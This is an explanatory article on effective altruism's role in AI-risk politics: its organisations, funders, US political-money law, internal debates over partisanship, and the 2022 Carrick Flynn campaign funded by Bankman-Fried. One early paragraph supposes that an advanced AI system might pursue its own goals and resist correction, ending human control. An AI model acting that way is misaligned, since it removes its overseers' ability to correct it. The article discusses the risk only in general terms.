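# Effective altruism and the politics of AI risk: staff, money, public campaigns and the dispute over taking sides

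## What effective altruism is and how it came to work on AI risk

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose followers try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do the most good they can with their money and careers. It began in the late 2000s as a search for the charities that save the most lives per dollar, and its followers later took up the treatment of farmed animals and the risk of global catastrophes as well. People in and around the movement built much of the early field of AI safety, which aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including loss of human control over it. Many people who work on AI safety today are not effective altruists, but many of the think tanks, fellowships and campaigns that have pressed American politicians to act on AI have EA funding and EA-trained staff. By late 2026, senior figures in the Trump administration were attacking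 the movement by name.

### From charity research to AI

In 1972 the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who thinks a passer-by should ruin their clothes to save a child drowning in a pond must also accept a duty to give up comforts to save lives in distant countries, because distance makes no moral difference. Institutions built on that idea came some 35 years later, according to an AFP explainer published in The Standard in October 2026. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance in 2007 to start GiveWell, which estimates how much good a charity does, whereas older evaluators had looked at overheads and executive pay. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income. It had about 11,500 members in 2026. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2012. According to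 Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*, members of its team and of the careers charity 80,000 Hours coined the term when they founded the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Effective altruists began by comparing charities, because some do far more good than others with the same money. The movement's introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, cites GiveWell's estimate that bednets against malaria save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while governments of rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save one. Effective altruists went on to compare whole causes, asking how large, how tractable and how neglected each problem is. Factory farming ranked high because nearly 10 billion land animals a year pass through it in the United States, while campaigns to end it receive about $97 million. The other main cause was global catastrophic risk, which includes pandemics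 and AI. Richard Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami who supports EA, described this last cause to AFP as "the most controversial one".

Effective altruists moved from poverty to catastrophic risks largely through longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists argue that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there may be vastly more of them, and that what people do now can affect how those future lives go, or whether they happen at all. If so, preventing an existential risk (a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) could do more good than almost anything else.

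Effective altruists took their concern about AI from the rationalists, an online community that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and values reasoning from evidence and probability. The two communities came to share many members. Yudkowsky had warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought this argument to a wide readership in 2014.

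Leading AI companies aim to build systems that equal or surpass people at every task. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that such systems will keep to human values, a problem researchers call the alignment problem. A system much more capable than its makers might pursue other goals and resist correction. At worst, humanity would permanently lose control of its future or die out. Even systems that obey could give extreme power to the few people who command them.

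A decade ago, the case for working on AI risk rested on expected value. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the probability looked low but the outcome would be so big that it justified attention. Berger, who came from global health, was sceptical at first. The Economist's editors object to this style of argument in a leader that also ran in Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*. They argue that nobody can assess calculations that stretch so far into the future, and that extinction is so dire that even a tiny chance of it will swamp the needs of people alive today. This objection is strongest when the danger is remote. If AI that outperforms people arrives within a decade, as many forecasters expect, most of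 the people at risk are already alive, and a person can reject longtermism and still share the worry. The same editors credit effective altruists with repeatedly predicting correctly how fast AI would progress.

### A movement without members

EA has no formal membership, so nobody can join it or be expelled from it. *Effective altruism in depth* counts anyone who applies the movement's principles as a participant, whatever they give and whichever cause they choose. AFP reported in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026) that EA also has no leader or spokesperson. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement but does not direct it.

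This looseness matters politically because any claim that a person or organisation "is EA" depends on whether the speaker counts funding, friendships, past employment or beliefs. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of the movement. Yet Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder, was once his roommate, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company. Critics of EA can cite such ties to describe the movement as very large, even though the people they include can truthfully say they never joined it.

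Estimates of effective altruism's size count people by what they do. *Effective altruism in depth* puts the number of people applying the ideas at "tens of thousands", in more than 70 countries. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again* gives more detailed figures for users of the centre's own programmes, grouped by commitment. About 58,000 people took at least one small step in 2025, which for most of them meant viewing three or more pages of the movement's website. About 10,000 engaged repeatedly, 4,900 had begun to take substantial action, and roughly 2,700 had gone on to jobs that the centre considers high-impact. Each group includes the smaller ones after it. All four had grown by 20–25% in a year, after two years of moderate decline that followed the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried.

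EA's few thousand committed followers are spread over many countries and make a negligible voting bloc. Any political influence EA has comes from the jobs its followers hold and the money its donors give.

### What the main organisations do

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the EA Global conferences, helps university and city groups, and hosts the EA Forum, the website where people in the movement do most of their public arguing. The conferences drew 2,943 people in 2025. That year 11,419 people logged in to the Forum, but only 1,798 of them read at least 20 posts and also wrote a post or comment. CEA had 66 core staff at the end of 2025 and spent $21.8 million on operations that year, according to its report *Building sustainable momentum* (2026).

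80,000 Hours, a London nonprofit that MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded in 2011, is named after the number of hours in a typical career. It researches which careers do the most good and offers advice, a podcast and a job board. In 2025 it made AI its main focus. It matters for politics because it has steered many young people towards AI research and policy who might otherwise have gone into consulting or academia.

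The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, is older than effective altruism. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 under another name, and for most of its history its staff did mathematical research on alignment. They came to think this research would not succeed in time, and MIRI turned to persuading the public and governments that the world should halt the race to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made that case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

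The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, does technical research and trains newcomers. It became widely known in May 2023 for a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

People with EA ties also helped to start or fund the companies whose products they fear. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the movement's largest donors. Their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017. Forbes India's *Change agents* records that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. The founders and funders hoped that people who understood the danger would control the technology. The Economist's editors judge that these efforts led to more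 labs and more competition, which probably sped up AI development.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving is far larger than any other funder in the network. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, and was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. By September 2026 it had given away about $7 billion across all its causes, most of it from the couple. It began funding AI safety in 2015. The field was then so small that the money went mainly to early research centres and training, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). A $250,000 grant in 2019 supported a summer programme for students that now trains cohorts of around 100 researchers.

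Its spending has since multiplied. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building up the field, with more than $1 billion on track for 2026. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its staff say they are moving quickly because they think transformative AI may come within a few years, and because they want capable organisations to be ready before a wave of new donors arrives.

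For the other funders the best overview is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which its compilers, a small funding platform, last updated on 1 November 2026. Many of its numbers are estimates. These are its largest entries for AI safety:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
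| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million |

Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because it includes all of two funds, one of which also pays for work on other catastrophes. With the smaller funders included, the list totals roughly $1.85 billion for 2026, though this counts some money twice where one funder gives through another. Coefficient's share falls from about 70% in 2025 to a little over half in 2026, partly because of the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is not an EA body and had not yet published a list of its grants in this area.

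The smaller funders want different things. Longview mostly advises rich donors on where to give. Astralis supports AI safety work in Europe and Asia, and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI. Moskovitz joined him as a second donor in 2026, so the fund that might have been an alternative to Coefficient now gets part of its money from the same person.

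Most of EA's money goes to causes other than AI. Zachary Robinson, who heads CEA, told AFP in November 2026 that global health had received much more than AI for many years. At Coefficient, however, the two now receive nearly equal amounts. In July 2026 it announced $1 billion for GiveWell, about as much as it expects to commit to AI safety this year. The comparison is rough because some of the AI grants cover two or three years of work. The Forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* invited debate about whether the gift was wise.

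Much more money may follow. Anthropic has listed its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many of its employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety. Opponents of AI regulation already use this prospect to claim that one AI company's shareholders will pay for campaigns to regulate its rivals. Coefficient has tried to forestall the charge. By default it passes its equity in the AI companies it invests in to a malaria charity, and Moskovitz moved the Anthropic shares, worth an estimated $500 million in late 2025, into a nonprofit vehicle.

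### How American law divides political money

US tax and election law classify political work by the kind of organisation that does it.

A 501(c)(3) is an ordinary charity, such as a think tank or research institute. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, the charity may lobby only within limits and may not support or oppose any candidate. Most of the organisations described above are 501(c)(3)s or their foreign equivalents, which is one reason the network spent its first decade on research, training and advice.

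A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" organisation. It may lobby without limit and do some election work, so long as elections are not its main purpose. Its donors get no tax deduction, but it can generally keep their names private. Advocates often run the two types as a pair. The Center for AI Safety, for instance, has a separate Action Fund that lobbies for bills.

Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums to help or defeat candidates, but may not coordinate that spending with the candidates they support. They must disclose their donors. When a donor is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, though, the disclosure may name only the nonprofit and not the people who funded it.

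Hard money is money donated directly to a candidate's campaign. In the 2025–26 cycle, one person could legally give a federal candidate up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election, with the donor's name on the public record. A dollar of hard money is worth more to a candidate than a dollar in a super PAC, because the campaign decides how to spend it and because broadcasters must sell candidates advertising time at their lowest rate in the weeks before an election. Under the cap, a billionaire can give a campaign no more than a software engineer can, which gives an advantage to a network with many well-paid people who are willing to give at the same time.

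### Inside game and outside game

Campaigners distinguish two ways of using such resources. In the inside game, they seek influence through experts, staff and private meetings. For example, a fellow in a Senate office might draft a clause, a think tank might brief an agency, or officials of both parties might call a researcher for advice. This approach depends on trust and works best on issues that few voters follow. In the outside game, campaigners use advertisements, protests, petitions and elections to make politicians fear the consequences of doing nothing. This takes many supporters or money, and it usually means naming opponents.

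Until 2022 effective altruists worked almost entirely within institutions, though they already had the money to campaign publicly. Vox's *How effective altruism went from a niche movement to a billion-dollar force*, published that year, put the wealth behind the movement at about $26.6 billion and noted that its main benefactors had become more political. Bankman-Fried, Tuna and Moskovitz had all been among the biggest donors to Joe Biden's 2020 campaign. Nearly half of the $26.6 billion belonged to Bankman-Fried, who lost it within months of the article's publication.

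The two approaches can conflict. A Republican office that welcomes a neutral adviser on AI may reconsider if the adviser's funder is also paying to unseat Republicans, and a protest movement may distrust colleagues who dine with people from the companies it pickets. The conflict also affects funders. The organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds said in 2026 that it did not want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI.

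Supporters of open political action argue that experts working quietly cannot win binding limits on AI against companies that lobby and spend heavily, and that voters who already worry about AI need someone to organise them. Opponents argue that campaigns and partisan money will turn AI risk into one party's cause and drive away allies in the other party, whose support is needed to pass any lasting protection.

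## The custom of avoiding party politics, and the arguments over it

Effective altruists were wary of party politics well before they began arguing over campaigns. In 2020 the moderators of the EA Forum turned the habit into a rule.

### The Forum's rule and a withdrawn post

The moderators published *Politics on the EA Forum* during that year's US presidential race. It limits which political posts appear on the homepage but doesn't ban any. Posts go into a "Personal Blog" category if they support or oppose a candidate, neutrally ask for opinions on one, or discuss a policy with only a tenuous link to the movement's main causes. Posts in this category are left off the homepage but still appear in the full list. General methods for scoring candidates can stay on the homepage, as can policy questions tied to a core cause, such as a campaign to increase Canadian aid. The moderators kept the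 right to make exceptions, and gave the example of a "Destroy Human Civilization" party leading the polls in a nuclear-armed country.

They said that, in their experience, partisan discussion polarises public forums, takes up a community's attention and becomes emotional. One moderator, writing in a personal capacity that October, added that when movements become political, they often spend more and more of their time on politics and lose focus on everything else. LessWrong, the rationalists' main website, had limited election talk in January 2020. Its *Mod Notice about Election Discussion* says that when politics takes over a forum, people who came for something else leave or face harassment.

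In October 2020 Ian David Moss posted *Introducing Landslide Coalition, an EA-themed giving circle*. The circle's members were looking for the best ways to help Democrats win. Within 12 hours readers had voted the post down almost to zero, and Moss withdrew it and split it in two. In *Recommendations for prioritizing political engagement in the 2020 US elections* (2020), he told people who already agreed where to give and volunteer. By then the circle had more than 35 individuals and families and had moved over $315,000 to campaigns and charities. In *When does it make sense to support/oppose political candidates on EA grounds?* (2020), he took up the general question, and this time readers argued with him at length. The moderators' rule would only have kept the original post off the homepage, so the custom of avoiding party politics was evidently stronger than the rule.

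Complaints continued during the 2024 election, when a user asked the moderators, in *Politics and the EA Forum*, to justify keeping their partisan post off the homepage. Another user replied that arguments over a single EA organisation had been just as heated, and that the candidates' positions mattered far more. A critic of the policy pointed out that nobody had defined a "main" cause or a "tenuous" link, and proposed a trial period with political posts on the homepage. A trial would have produced some evidence about the EA Forum itself, which the critic thought was better behaved than most, whereas the rule rests on the moderators' general experience of public forums.

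### Two blog posts from 2007

The movement took much of its language about politics from two posts written before it had its name. In *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that early humans could die for being on the wrong side of a political argument, so people evolved to treat arguments as soldiers, supporting every argument for their own side and attacking every argument for the other.

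The post's advice is much narrower than its title. Yudkowsky tells writers who want to make a point about science or rationality not to illustrate it with current politics. His example is a puzzle from AI research: all Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are pacifists, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, so is Nixon a pacifist? The puzzle works just as well without Nixon, but including him distracts readers and may make Republican students feel unwelcome. Yudkowsky adds, "I'm not saying that I think we should be apolitical", and calls politics an important domain for individuals to reason about. Many people remembered only the title. One LessWrong commenter later summarized the post as an instruction not to talk about politics on the site. *Politics is an EA blindspot* (2025), an essay cross-posted to the Forum, suggests that the catchphrase may have convinced many effective altruists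 that politics is not worth trying to be rational about.

In the second post, *Policy Tug-O-War* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson pictures all possible policies as a space with thousands or millions of dimensions. Public debate covers only a few of them, such as more or less tax. Political scientists have found that a single left–right dimension accounts for 85% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. Hanson compares each familiar dispute to a rope with a crowd at each end. A newcomer who joins one end will hardly move it, and has little reason to think they know better than the crowd which way it should go. He advises pulling the rope sideways, where few people will resist and few will have already looked for improvements. On tax, that means leaving the overall rate alone and asking what to tax, or whether this year's bill should depend on last year's income.

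Hanson also limits this advice to people who have a secure position and a relevant audience. He warns that they will struggle to win support or attention, and that others will suspect them of disloyalty. Effective altruists liked the idea anyway, because it described what they were already doing. One of them wrote on the Forum that nobody would filibuster to stop a charity handing out malaria nets. But in 2025 the Trump administration made deep cuts to foreign aid, which *Politics is an EA blindspot* calls probably the biggest event in global health this decade. Most of the community had not expected the cuts.

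### Damage to judgement

The oldest argument for caution builds on Yudkowsky's comparison of political arguments to soldiers. On this view, effective altruists have little to offer the world except a willingness to weigh evidence evenly. Partisans stop doing that, so a movement that takes a side gives up its main asset.

One reader who replied to Moss described how this happens to a group even if no member changes their mind. A view becomes associated with the group, people who disagree gradually leave, and their leaving strengthens the association. The reader had seen this happen on another thoughtful forum, where most participants ended up planning to vote for Trump.

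Silence about politics can also damage judgement. *Politics is an EA blindspot* argues that members take their cue from senior figures and conclude that politics cannot matter much when those figures say nothing about it in public. Organisations that analyse the political situation keep the results to themselves, so nobody else can build on them. Some people have avoided bias by remaining uninformed, and they carry on as though Washington still worked roughly as it did under Biden.

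Another answer came in 2022 from an effective altruist who campaigns against rat poison. She argued that members hold politics to a standard they apply to nothing else. A charity might have to bribe an official to get bednets delivered, and few effective altruists would think the bribe had corrupted its view of whether bednets work, because they keep the research apart from the delivery. She proposed a similar separation in politics, so that the people who decide what matters are not the people who campaign for it. This would be hard in a small movement where researchers and campaigners share friends and funders, but it is a more precise remedy than avoiding politics. She also conceded that a law full of compromises can block a better one later, and that a ban on one poison may only lead exterminators to switch to another that is nearly as bad.

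### Losing one party

People who fear losing one party's support assume that laws on AI will have to survive changes of government, and that politicians and voters distrust causes they associate with their opponents.

American gun control shows the danger of a policy question becoming partisan. Until the late 1970s, officials and experts handled it largely as a matter of crime prevention. In 1977 activists took over the National Rifle Association's convention and turned the group from hunting and marksmanship to the defence of gun rights. Gun control became a test of party identity, and states passed much more extreme laws in both directions. Even so, most people in both parties would still stop someone under a domestic violence restraining order from buying a gun. Whether a partisan fight over AI would be a disaster therefore depends partly on how much regulation safety requires. A few basic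 rules might survive the fight, but an ambitious programme probably would not.

Moss disputed that taking sides makes a movement weak, pointing out that the civil rights movement, the campaign against apartheid and the gun rights movement were all highly political and all changed a great deal. A reader replied that all of them had risked a big fight to do so. The reader said effective altruists were only a few thousand people, many of them trying to enter technical posts where they could get things done without such a fight. If some of them took a side, in the reader's view, they would make the others' work harder, because bills that used to pass quietly would become part of the larger political fight. The reader suggested limiting the damage by acting as individuals, keeping the movement's best-known figures uninvolved, and supporting candidates in both parties.

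*Politics is an EA blindspot* also defends nonpartisanship for most members, but says that advocates as a whole should be bipartisan, with open Democrats and open Republicans each working with their own party. Large companies, the cryptocurrency industry and the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC do this. It is difficult to find open Republicans for this work.

In a 2024 survey of 2,078 effective altruists, 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right or centre-right, while 7.3% called themselves libertarian. The survey measured outlook rather than party registration, many respondents live outside the United States, and nobody knows how well they represent the movement. Even so, they were far more left-leaning than the 3,288 US adults in YouGov's *Political Viewpoint* poll from late 2024, of whom 26% were left of centre and 34% right of centre. Since 2022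 the share of effective altruists who are firmly left has fallen and the share who are centre-left has grown, but the share on the right has not grown. Respondents on the right in 2022 were somewhat less likely than others to take the survey again in 2024. That would fit with dissenters leaving the movement, though the numbers are too small to prove it.

One member has called the skew an artefact of how people label themselves, arguing that most effective altruists are educated city professionals with technocratic, broadly liberal opinions, and that such people tend to call themselves "centre-left". This explanation may not reassure a Republican senator's staff.

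The imbalance leaves the movement with very few of the recruits that a bipartisan strategy needs. One reader of the 2025 essay proposed that the smaller side should post more often to even out the debate, but at the ratio in the survey, each member on the right would have to post about 16 times as often as each member on the left. The imbalance also means that members' arguments for backing Democrats get too little scrutiny. In 2020 a commenter observed that nobody on the Forum had challenged the pro-Democratic posts on their merits, and said he was afraid to write anything that might make him look like a Trump supporter. Others thought the fear exaggerated, but members learn little from a debate if only one side feels safe taking part.

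A neutral forum does not make the movement neutral either. Moskovitz and Tuna publicly supported Democrats, and a commenter on *Has EA given up on politics?* noted that people could read the main funder's donations as the movement's tacit endorsement. One explanation given in the same discussion for the movement's apparent silence on politics is that members who work in politics prefer not to mention effective altruism.

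### Crowded ground

A third argument uses the movement's own method for choosing causes, which holds that an extra dollar or hour does the most good where few others are working. American elections already absorb vast amounts of both, and every gain provokes the other side to spend more, so effective altruists should put their resources elsewhere. A reader of Birnbaum (2024), in *EAs Shouldn’t Talk About (Most) Politics*, found this almost trivially true, and added that the loss of goodwill for neglected causes will outweigh whatever small good a member does in a popular dispute.

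Moss granted that elections are usually a bad investment. But whether a cause is neglected is only one of the movement's three tests, and he thought the 2020 election was important enough to outweigh how crowded the field was. After an hour or two of research, one effective altruist estimated that a Kamala Harris victory in 2024 would send about $16 billion more to international aid over four years than a Trump victory. If so, raising Harris's chances by even a tenth of a percentage point would add $16 million in expected aid. Sceptics answered that Moskovitz was already among the ten largest donors of that cycle, and that the whole movement's effort would probably have affected only Trump's opinion of the movement.

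That exchange concerns the most crowded contest in the world. Crowding is a much weaker objection to getting involved in a House primary, where a few million dollars can be most of the money spent, or in an issue on which few candidates have a fixed view. The effective altruists who backed Carrick Flynn's run for Congress in 2022 had reasoned similarly.

### Careers in government

The custom also protects individuals' chances of working in government. Administrations check the loyalty of the people they appoint and can look up their donations, so a gift too small to affect any election can keep someone out of a job where they might do important work. *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* reports that people in AI policy have ruled themselves out of posts by giving less than $10.

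*Considerations around career costs of political donations* (2025), by an anonymous writer who interviewed people with first-hand experience, gives the fullest account of the risk to careers. The risk depends on the kind of job. Even tiny donations matter for the roughly 4,000 political appointees, whom an administration can dismiss at will. The writer had heard of one person who lost a fairly important appointment over a $25 donation to Hillary Clinton years before. Screening the roughly 2.4 million civil servants by party is illegal, and the writer did not think that the Trump administration did it systematically. The writer still estimated that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats made it about 20% harder to get a civil service job. Giving to both parties does not restore neutrality. A donor who wants to make up for past gifts needs a convincing change of heart and has to give about five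 times as much to the new side.

These figures come from conversations and guesswork, and the stories may be unrepresentative, since people rarely learn why they didn't get a job. The writer also thought that a public link to effective altruism or AI safety might be a bigger obstacle than party affiliation, under Biden as well as Trump. If so, members who give up political donations but keep the movement on their CVs still face the bigger obstacle.

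The main objection is that if everyone followed the advice, politicians who take up AI safety would face well-funded opponents with no help from the people who asked them to act. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* addresses this by advising only people with an unusually good chance of serving in a Republican administration to hold back from giving to Democrats. It gives an estimate of one to five very senior people who might be needed for such roles, and describes a need for more than 40 as hard to imagine. It argues that most technical researchers will never move into government and so have little to lose by giving, but that they should skip donations under $500 a year, which carry the career risk and do little good.

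Marcus Abramovitch was blunter in the discussion of *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, an appeal for donations to a New York legislator who had written an AI safety bill. He argued that people far overestimate their chances of moving into government, especially within three years, and use the possibility as a reason never to donate. The appeal had told readers to weigh the career risk before giving. By late 2025, then, the custom had loosened enough for members to raise money openly for a candidate.

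### A second cause

A newer argument, posted on LessWrong in 2026, is that AI safety advocates should speak only about the politics that their goal requires. They cannot stay out of politics entirely if they ask governments to license AI systems, control chip exports or sign treaties. But people judge a warning partly by whether those who give it behave as if it were true. If an astronomer warned Congress that an asteroid had a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035, then spent the time between hearings posting about zoning reform, listeners would wonder how real the asteroid was. Opinions on housing, immigration or the Middle East also push away listeners who disagree with them, and AI safety needs support from people who disagree about all those subjects.

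Supporters of the custom cite climate change as a precedent. Activists had a universal message, but companies threatened by carbon taxes spent decades presenting climate policy as a left-wing concern. Activists then helped them by taking up one unrelated cause after another, until sceptical Republicans concluded that supporting climate policy meant accepting the other causes too.

Some readers objected that the line between the main cause and a second one is itself political. One of them expects AI to produce dictatorship before it produces extinction. That reader considers suspicion of concentrated private power central to AI safety, and thinks the movement made a serious mistake by keeping its distance from the left, because this made it easier for people worried about AI to take jobs at AI companies. Another reader replied that the left is a poor partner for people who think AI could end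 the world, because it mostly dismisses AI as a scam, and that Republicans hold power now.

*Politics is an EA blindspot* contradicts the argument more directly, holding that politicians are more likely to support a cause when its advocates are already their allies on other issues. Both claims are plausible, because advocates' support for a second cause builds trust with politicians who agree with it and destroys trust with those who don't. Building alliances on other issues can therefore work for a movement with committed members in both parties, but will mostly harm one whose members nearly all lean the same way. An organisation that works only on AI can follow the rule of a single cause more easily than effective altruists can, since they also campaign against factory farming, which many rural conservatives will never like.

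### When taking sides pays

A simple calculation helps to show what the disagreement turns on. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose an AI safety bill has a 10% chance of passing, whichever party governs, if its advocates stay neutral. If they side with the friendlier party, the chance rises to 40% when that party governs and falls to 2% when the other one does. Call the friendly party's chance of governing *p*. Taking sides then gives the bill an overall chance of

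0.40*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*) = 0.02 + 0.38*p*

This exceeds 10% when *p* is greater than 8/38, or about 21%. In an even contest, taking sides raises the bill's chance of passing from 10% to 21%. On these numbers, a movement should stay neutral only if its friends are very likely to lose.

The result changes if the other party stays hostile after the first term. Suppose advocates try to pass one bill in every presidential term. The friendly party gives special help only in the first term, but the other party stays hostile for *n* terms after that, and whenever it governs during those terms, a bill's chance of passing is 2% instead of 10%. Each later term lowers the expected number of bills passed by 0.08(1 − *p*), and taking sides increases the expected total only if *p* is greater than 8(*n* + 1)/(38 + 8*n*).

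| Later terms of hostility | Friendly party's chance of governing must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21% |
| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 62% |

After three terms of resentment, an even contest is no longer enough to justify taking sides. Repeal also weakens the case for it. Suppose that a law passed with the friendly party's help lasts into the next term only if that party wins again, while any other law survives. In an even contest, the chance of having a law in force next term is 11% for advocates who took sides and 10% for those who stayed neutral, so repeal removes almost all of the advantage of taking sides.

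People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years may be more willing to take sides, because a grudge that lasts until the 2040s may not matter to them. But they also have to care more about who governs in the next few years. Siding with Democrats brings little early benefit in Washington, where a Republican president will sign or veto federal bills until January 2029. The early benefit is much larger in California or New York, where Democrats control the whole state government.

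The calculation also assumes that advocates can keep AI from becoming a party issue by staying neutral, and the climate precedent casts doubt on that. If companies opposed to regulation can make AI a party issue whatever advocates do, the unfriendly party's support falls to 2% either way. Neutral advocates would then lose that party's votes without gaining the other party's help, so taking sides would be the better choice whatever the odds.

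## Carrick Flynn's 2022 campaign for Congress and the collapse of FTX

Effective altruists first tried to elect one of their own in the spring of 2022, when Carrick Flynn ran in a Democratic primary for a US House seat in Oregon. A political committee funded mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $11 million on the race, but Flynn came second of nine candidates, with half as many votes as the winner. That November, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt, and a jury later convicted him of defrauding its customers. Flynn's defeat and FTX's collapse support different conclusions about EA in politics, but people tend to treat them as one argument against it because both involved the same donor.

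### A candidate for pandemic prevention

Oregon gained a sixth House seat after the 2020 census. The new district ran from the suburbs south-west of Portland to Salem. Joe Biden had carried the area by 13 points, so the winner of the Democratic primary on 17 May 2022 would have a good chance of winning the seat.

Flynn's life story, as he submitted it to Ballotpedia's *Oregon's 6th Congressional District election, 2022 (May 17 Democratic primary)*, suited a campaign well. He grew up poor in Vernonia, Oregon, and a flood left his family homeless when he was young. He attended the University of Oregon on a foundation's scholarship, then Yale Law School. He later co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford and joined the research faculty at Georgetown University. He was openly an effective altruist and a vegan, had worked in Kenya, Liberia and four other developing countries, and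 had published on superintelligent AI with Nick Bostrom.

AI risk played no visible part in the campaign. Flynn ran on jobs, a green economy, fixing Congress and preventing pandemics, and when he spoke of advanced technology he meant factories in Oregon. His supporters on the EA Forum cared most about preventing pandemics. The Biden administration had published a $65 billion plan to prevent the next one, and Congress had funded almost none of it. Supporters thought that few members of Congress opposed the plan but none treated it as their main issue, and that one who did could greatly improve its chances. Some argued that with trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, even a less than 1% chance of success would justify the cost.

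Individual effective altruists gave about $900,000 to Flynn's campaign, by one supporter's estimate, which would be most of the $1.15 million it raised. One appeal on the Forum was titled *The best $5,800 I've ever donated to pandemic prevention*. That was the most one person could then give a candidate for the primary and general elections combined. The blogger jefftk (2026) recalls in *Coming Around To Political Donations* that he hesitated, talked it over at length and then made his household's first political donation since college.

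A commenter on the Forum post *The best $5,800 I've ever donated to pandemic prevention* was confident that such posts lowered the quality of discussion there, though he allowed that they might still be worthwhile. Another member, Oliver Habryka, worried that people with evidence against the campaign would keep it to themselves.

### Who paid for the advertising

Most of the money supporting Flynn came from Protect Our Future, a super PAC separate from his campaign, founded in January 2022 to elect "champions for pandemic prevention". FactCheck.org's profile, *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022), records that it had raised $28 million by the end of June, including $23 million from Bankman-Fried, whose fortune was then estimated at $21 billion. Nishad Singh, the head of engineering at FTX, gave another $1 million. The PAC's president had previously worked for Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying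 group run by Bankman-Fried's brother, Gabriel, and the PAC considered that group's endorsements when choosing candidates.

Two other committees bought advertising for Flynn. Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn Are All Backed* (2022) traced both to Bankman-Fried. The exact figures for Protect Our Future come from ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures*.

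| Committee | Spending in the primary | Connection to Bankman-Fried |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Our Future | $10,452,690 for Flynn; $935,705 against Andrea Salinas | He gave most of its money |
| Justice Unites Us | $846,000 for Flynn | Protect Our Future was its only donor |
| House Majority PAC | Nearly $1 million for Flynn | He had given it $6 million |

Together they spent more than $13 million. According to Willamette Week, Protect Our Future spent more on Flynn than any single PAC had ever spent on a candidate in a House primary. Nearly half of the committee's spending on House races up to mid-August went to this district.

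### Why the money became the story

Flynn's rivals began to complain in March, when the campaign of Matt West, an Intel engineer, asked the Federal Election Commission to investigate whether Flynn's team had given Protect Our Future footage for an advertisement before releasing it publicly, which would have been illegal coordination. Willamette Week's *Congressional Campaign Alleges Super PAC and Democratic Candidate for Oregon's New Seat* (2022) reported that Flynn's campaign denied this and offered evidence against it. West's cryptocurrency policy was to use decentralised finance to make the financial system fairer. Flynn, as far as his supporters could tell, had no strong views on cryptocurrency.

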